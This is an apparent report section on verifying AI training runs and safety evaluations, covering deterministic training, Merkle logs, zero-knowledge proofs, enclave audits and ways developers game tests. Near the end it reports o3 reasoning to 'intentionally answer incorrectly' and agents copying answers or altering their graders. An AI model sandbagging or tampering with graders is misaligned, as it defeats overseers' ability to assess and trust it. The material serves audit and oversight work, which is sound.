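Computers round after nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

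A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. The resulting rounding errors are tiny at first but grow over thousands of steps, so an honest auditor can't simply compare hashes and has to judge whether the weights are close enough. In the SciCheck tests on the image classifier, some verifiers' tolerances were as high as 0.84, on a scale where a completely fabricated segment has an error of 1.

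Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences between GPUs by recording how the trainer rounded. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds after each layer, and logs the direction of rounding whenever another GPU might round the other way. The auditor uses the logged directions when repeating the calculation. This gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image classifier and for GPT-2. It increased the trainer's time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

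If repeating a training run produces identical weights, the developer and an auditor can use Merkle trees to settle disputes about it. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds its own tree over the checkpoints. If the roots differ, the two sides compare hashes down the trees until they find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about 14 comparisons for 8,370 checkpoints. A judge then re-executes only the training segment leading to that checkpoint to see who is wrong. This also protects the developer from a false accusation.

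### Deterministic training

A developer can also fix the order of every calculation from the beginning. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish deterministic training, which gives the same bits whenever the same machine repeats it, from reproducible training, which also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware.

A team at the company Gensyn used its RepOps library, which *Verde* (2025) also describes, to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters reproducibly. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. The team published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can re-execute a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and compare the resulting hash with the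 published one.

With exact re-execution, the auditor needs neither a tolerance nor a reference run. The segment with 35 genuine steps out of 50 would have failed, and a forged batch would have to produce exactly the same weights as the real one to pass. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain that rewards useful training, depends on this exactness because its verifiers compare only hashes of the results.

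Reproducible training took about five times as long as ordinary optimized training on the same GPUs. Hashing added six seconds per step, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of that by doing it on the GPU.

Developers of frontier models are unlikely to accept a fivefold overhead, but determinism on a single type of hardware adds much less. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. One common way of dividing large models among GPUs still lacks an efficient deterministic version. Even so, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes fully reproducible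 reinforcement learning, so exact re-execution may also work where the data-dependent seed doesn't.

The auditor of such a run would need the same type of chip as the developer and would still have to choose which steps to check. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run, but a developer that keeps its weights and data secret can't use volunteers.

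### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-execution requires the developer to show somebody its weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. It proves cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result and reveals nothing else about the private inputs. The developer would prove that training on the data under one root turned checkpoint B into checkpoint C, and the auditor would check the proof without seeing the data or either checkpoint.

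Proving every step of a large run is still far too slow. The standard example is a proof for VGG-11, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues report that it takes 22 minutes per training step for a version with 10 million parameters, while Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report about 15 minutes in *zkLLMPoT*. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps would take three and a half to five months.

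Proofs of fine-tuning are faster to produce if the developer changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many weights the developer adds. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. The auditor can check the proof of a single step in under 10 milliseconds.

Liang and colleagues gain speed by having the developer prove only how well a finished checkpoint predicts text. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the text. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Despite the "proof of training" in the system's name, the proof provides no evidence of how the developer produced the checkpoint, so a glued run would pass if its final model performed as claimed.

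Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a frontier developer could prove that a random sample of its training computation was done correctly. At every training step, the GPUs would compute Merkle roots over intermediate results from each layer of the model. The auditor would later choose a step and some entries from its results, and the developer would prove that each entry followed from the committed inputs. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the probability that 4,605 random entries would include none of the wrong ones is about $10^{-20}$. That probability applies only to the step the auditor chose, so a developer that falsified a few steps could still escape detection.

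They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years and add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Nobody has built the system yet. They list 13 unsolved problems and consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for models with more than a million parameters. They say nobody has done this, which is hard to reconcile with the VGG-11 proof, although that model's 10 million parameters are still a tiny fraction of a frontier model's.

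### Computation that the writer never logged

All these methods start from what the developer chose to log. In the gluing example, the auditor might discover that no training led from A to B, but wouldn't learn about the 2,000 steps on pirated books. If the developer released the honest model and kept the other one, re-execution would find nothing wrong.

To discover unlogged training, an auditor needs evidence that the developer didn't write. Large training runs provide some, because the servers have to exchange gradients or other intermediate results at every step. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on the network cables hash this traffic and give the signed hashes to the auditor, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. The auditor later picks some hashes at random. In a secure room, the developer has to produce the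 matching traffic and show that rerunning its declared work generates the same traffic. Traffic from a secret training run wouldn't match any declared work.

The taps can also expose a fabricated run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include them in their design because a developer could otherwise commit to a consistent set of results for training that its cluster never carried out. With taps, the logged steps have to agree with messages that crossed the network at the time. This comparison requires deterministic training, since the traffic would otherwise differ slightly each time the training was re-run. It also requires a standard way to match the contents of network messages to the model's calculations, and finding one is among the 13 unsolved problems.

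A mismatch doesn't prove that the developer cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit or the auditor's software can make an error. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends that both sides measure the rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a cheater can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a treaty can collapse over an innocent fault.

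Taps on the cables between servers can't record traffic among the GPUs inside one server, or any traffic in a data center that the auditor doesn't know about. A secret frontier training run would be hard to fit into a single server, but a safety test takes much less computing power, and a developer might be able to run one there without producing traffic that the taps could record.

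## Evaluation records: copied, repeated and missing tests

An auditor who doubts a logged checkpoint can rerun the training that led to it. Repeating a safety test is less informative, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and the same model may fail a test once and pass it the next time. If the developer logged a pass and the auditor's rerun fails, the log could still be accurate.

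### What an evaluation entry should contain

An evaluation entry has to tie a score to one model and one occasion, which takes eight fields:

| Field | What the writer could do without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Present checkpoint A's result as checkpoint C's |
| Test version | Use an older, easier version of the test |
| Hash of the test software | Change the scoring program so that a failure counts as a pass |
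| Settings | Choose instructions or limits afterwards that explain away a bad result |
| Auditor's random challenge | Reuse old transcripts or prepare the answers in advance |
| Root of the transcripts | Rewrite the model's answers when someone questions the score |
| Score | Move the pass mark and report a new score from the same transcripts |
| Position in the log | Present an old test as the latest one |

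Changing the settings can reverse a result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a study of whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, instructions and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

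The entry should therefore include the exact instructions, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, and the limits on length and retries. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the log should contain what the grader saw, its scoring rules and its decision. This matters especially when the grader is another language model, which may grade the same answer differently on different days.

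*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI systems that assess grant applications. An enclave would sign a bundle containing a trusted timestamp, hashes of the application and the assessment, and evidence that the enclave had loaded the approved model, scoring rules and prompt. The bundle would then go into an append-only Merkle log.

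### Copying checkpoint A's pass to checkpoint C

Suppose checkpoint A passed the safety test in e3, and the developer expects checkpoint C to fail it. The developer could copy e3's transcripts and score into e7. If it copies the whole entry, e7 will contain the hash of A's weights, while e6 contains the hash of C's. An inclusion proof for e7 would still succeed, so the auditor has to compare e6 and e7 to detect the copying.

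But the developer writes its own entries, so it can put C's hash into the copy. The random challenge stops this form of copying. Once witnesses have signed a root that covers e6, the auditor sends a random number, which the test software uses to select the questions and seed the model's random choices. A's old transcripts can't be reused because they contain answers to a different selection of questions.

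The developer could also load A again, run it on the new questions and log the answers as C's. Neither field prevents this, because the developer itself reports the hash of the weights. The auditor could rerun a few of the questions on C's weights. If the test was deterministic, this should reproduce the logged answers exactly. The test could also run in an enclave that hashes the weights as it loads them.

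### Why the weights come before the questions

The auditor must not reveal the questions until the developer has logged the checkpoint. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can exploit questions revealed earlier. In its example, an insurer saves money by denying claims, and an auditor tests whether the insurer's model decides claims accurately.

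If the insurer knows the audit cases, it can train the model on those cases with the correct answers and on near-copies of each case labeled "deny". The model then gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. In the experiments, such a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same source. The insurer did train and test the model as it claimed, so cryptographic proofs of those steps still succeed.

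Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing private models and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Comparing the statistics of the training and audit data doesn't help, because the insurer can make the two look alike. They propose testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training data.

The attack can work even if the developer knows only some of the audit data. A random challenge therefore helps little if it selects from 200 questions the developer has already seen. The auditor needs a large private collection of questions and has to replace any that developers learn.

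### Repeating a test until it passes

A developer can also run a genuine test many times and log only the attempt that passed. If the model passes with probability $p$ per attempt, and the developer runs $n$ tests in private, the chance of getting at least one pass to log is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, the chance of at least one pass is 89%. For a model that passes one time in twenty, it is still 40% in ten attempts. The logged entry would have the right weights, transcripts and score, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

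The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If the model gives nearly the same answers every time, repeating the test helps less, though the developer can also vary the settings.

Repetition is much less effective against a stricter test, such as one that requires a model to pass five runs in a row. A model that passes each run with probability 0.2 then has a 0.03% chance of passing the test per attempt, and ten private attempts raise this only to 0.3%. A model that passes 99% of runs still has a 95% chance per attempt. All five runs have to belong to one test with one challenge, because a developer who could collect passes separately would need only about 25 runs to get five.

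### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers have repeated tests in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score.

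Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that process images. The lead researchers work at Cohere, which competes with both companies, but they disclose this and describe how they gathered the data.

To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high from luck alone.

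Real variants also differ in quality, which gives the developer a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In the paper's simulations, the best score also rises with the number of variants, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

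Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once. They also point out that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to the public, so a score could be copied from one model to another.

### Committing to a test plan

A developer could log a plan that fixes the test version, the settings, the pass mark and the checkpoints to test. In the example run, e1 could record a commitment to test every logged checkpoint within a day. If the log then had no evaluation between checkpoints B and C, an auditor would see that a test was missing.

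The plan should also include how the developer will interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological hazards, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

Registering a plan doesn't prevent a developer from running private tests first. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose earlier trials, but a dishonest researcher can lie about those.

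*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way around this for outside researchers. On March 25, 2026, its team registered a plan for testing models that hadn't been released yet, and later applied it to six of them. The team couldn't have tried those models before registering the plan, but the companies that built them could have.

The equivalent for a training run is to log the plan before the first checkpoint exists. The developer then can't design the plan around C's weaknesses, but can still test C privately before the official test.

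### Logging the start of every test

The developer could log each test before running it by adding a start entry that identifies the checkpoint. The auditor would send its challenge only after witnesses had signed the new root. If the developer started ten tests and logged only one pass, the log would contain nine start entries without results.

It might claim that the other nine tests crashed. Tests do go wrong in honest work. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports that its team halted four defective launches during its experiments and kept a record of 147 amendments and every negative result. An auditor could ask for the partial transcripts and count each unfinished test as a failure unless its transcript shows a technical fault.

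The challenge must fix the model's random choices as well as the questions. Otherwise the developer could run the test ten times under one challenge and log the best attempt, and its chance of passing would again be 89%.

Start entries work well against a process that takes over partway through the run. Once witnesses have signed a root that covers the start of B's test, the process can't suppress the result without leaving a visible gap. Whoever approves the model's release should therefore wait until every start entry has a result.

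### Letting an outside evaluator write the log

If an independent evaluator runs the tests and writes the entries, the developer can't leave out a failed test on its own, but the evaluator could still let it do so. The organizers of Chatbot Arena, an outside evaluator, had all the scores and let some companies withhold them. The evaluator must therefore log every result, and witnesses should sign its log as they would a developer's.

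An evaluator that sends questions over the internet sees only the answers. A developer could send the questions meant for C to a server running A, and the evaluator would unknowingly log A's answers under C's name. To prevent this, the evaluator needs the weights or an enclave that hashes them.

### Tests on an unlogged copy

None of these remedies reveals a test that the developer runs on an unlogged copy of the model. Suppose the developer copies checkpoint B to another machine, runs ten safety tests there and deletes the copy. Copying a file doesn't change it, so B's hash stays the same. The developer logs no start entry, asks for no challenge and doesn't contact the outside evaluator. The log is the same as it would have been without the tests, so no check of the log can reveal them.

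The remedies do limit what the developer gains. A lucky pass in private doesn't help if the official test uses a new challenge, because a model with a 20% chance of passing still has a 20% chance. Similarly, a company that picked the best of 27 identical variants would lose the 20 points it had gained by luck when that variant took the official test.

The developer still learns how the model is likely to perform. If it discovers a dangerous ability, it might tell nobody, train the model to hide the ability in similar tests, or leave the checkpoint out of the log. An auditor would need other evidence to find this out, such as staff testimony or records of how the developer used its computers.

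### Attestable Audits

Two recent systems use enclaves so that a developer can have a model tested without giving the evaluator its weights. In the system described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test software and questions. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement about it and publishes the result in a transparency log.

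According to the paper's text, the signature covers the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, together with the result. But the paper's pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing function and publishes the result separately. In a system that followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

A developer can also present an old signed result again. The paper notes that its protocols omit replay prevention, and the signed statement contains no challenge. The hash of the weights stops the developer from presenting A's pass as C's, but a developer that tested C ten times and passed once could show that pass whenever anyone asked. The other nine results would expose this if they reached the public log. A developer that controlled the server might keep a failure out of the log by cutting the connection, if it learned of the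 failure in time. The paper doesn't consider attacks that block communication. Adding the challenge and the result to the signed statement would prevent the replay, and a log entry at the start of each test would expose a missing result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with a small Llama model on an Amazon server without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary server and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary server and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper gives 21.7 times for the GPU comparison, which matches the ratio of the ordinary server's cost to the GPU's.) The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, so a test with a million tokens would take over six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

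Fitting the model into the enclave's memory required compressing its weights to 4 bits each. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the original on a GPU. An enclave can do the compression itself and sign the hashes of both versions, which links the tested model to the logged checkpoint. But the two versions can still differ in capability, so testing the compressed model might miss dangerous abilities that the original has.

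### Double Blind Evals

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a much more capable model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 GPU. The questions came from a private reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. This also lets the evaluators reuse questions without the developer learning them.

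Before sending anything, each side requests a signed hash of the enclave's software, with a random number to prevent replay. The weights arrive after the enclave has started, so this hash doesn't cover them. Trask and colleagues don't describe a signed result or a public log of results. The participants know which test they ran, but a regulator who received the score a month later couldn't tell whether it was the latest one or which checkpoint it belonged to. The enclave's program could solve this by hashing the weights and signing that hash together with the random number and the score.

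They put the extra computing overhead at under 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article, and report no measurement of their own. They think the main cost now is legal agreements and code review.

The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, and Google's services signed and verified the statement about the software. The enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding, and Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. AVERI, the nonprofit that evaluated the answers, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

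### Signed conversation transcripts

An evaluation entry needs a Merkle root over the transcripts, which *VCT* (Verifiable Conversation Transcript) can compute. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) designed it for ordinary chatbot conversations, which courts have begun to use as evidence. VCT hashes each question and answer together with the model's name and settings, any attached files, the time, and the hash of the previous exchange.

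If a user edits a question or asks for a new answer, the conversation splits into branches. The system computes a Merkle root over the ends of the branches, then another over all the user's conversations. Both the user and the company running the model sign this second root. In a safety test, a developer that regenerated an answer until it looked harmless would therefore leave a branch for each attempt. Deleting a conversation leaves a marker that contains its old root.

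VCT also protects against some replays. If the company first sends a user's device an outdated record and later supplies the missing exchanges, the device detects from the exchanges' times that it should have received them earlier, and does not sign.

In a test with 100 exchanges of about 21 kilobytes each, the hashes and signatures increased storage by only 0.9%, and adding an exchange took only about 9 milliseconds.

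VCT would need several changes before an auditor could rely on it for safety tests. It records the model's name rather than a hash of its weights, so one model's transcripts could pass as another's if both had the same name. It records an exchange only after the model has finished answering, so a developer could interrupt an alarming answer and leave no record of the question. The prototype also omits the prefixes that distinguish leaves from inner nodes.

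The two signatures are useful because a user and a company have different interests, and Xing and colleagues don't cover collusion between the user and the company. A developer that tests its own model plays both roles, so it holds both keys and can sign anything it likes. An outside evaluator should hold the user's key instead.

### What transcripts reveal that a score can't

Kirgis and colleagues show that readers can learn a lot from transcripts. They studied 13 models on 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Language models searched the transcripts for answers the grader had unfairly marked wrong, and the researchers then checked each case.

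Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, the models had succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of the tasks, or 40.0% after the researchers removed the faulty ones. The models therefore almost never succeeded in all five attempts on a faulty task.

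In a test for dangerous abilities, such faults would make a model look safer than it is. If C "passed" because a tool was broken or the grader rejected correct answers, the score in e7 would be accurate but misleading, and only the transcripts would show why. The transcripts might also show that the model failed on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" because doing too well would have unwelcome consequences.

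Transcripts can also show that an agent passed a test without solving it. Agents have found the answers to cybersecurity exercises in online blogs, copied solutions from a project's later history and altered the program that graded them.

Two models with similar scores can also behave differently. On the airline tasks, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

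To detect such problems, a reader needs the model's full instructions, reasoning and tool use, and any error messages. Developers may be reluctant to share all of this, since transcripts can contain trade secrets or dangerous information. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting some passages and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. If each message is a separate leaf under the transcripts' root, a developer can withhold one message and still prove that the others are unchanged. The auditor should choose which transcripts to read, because a developer could leave out the alarming ones.
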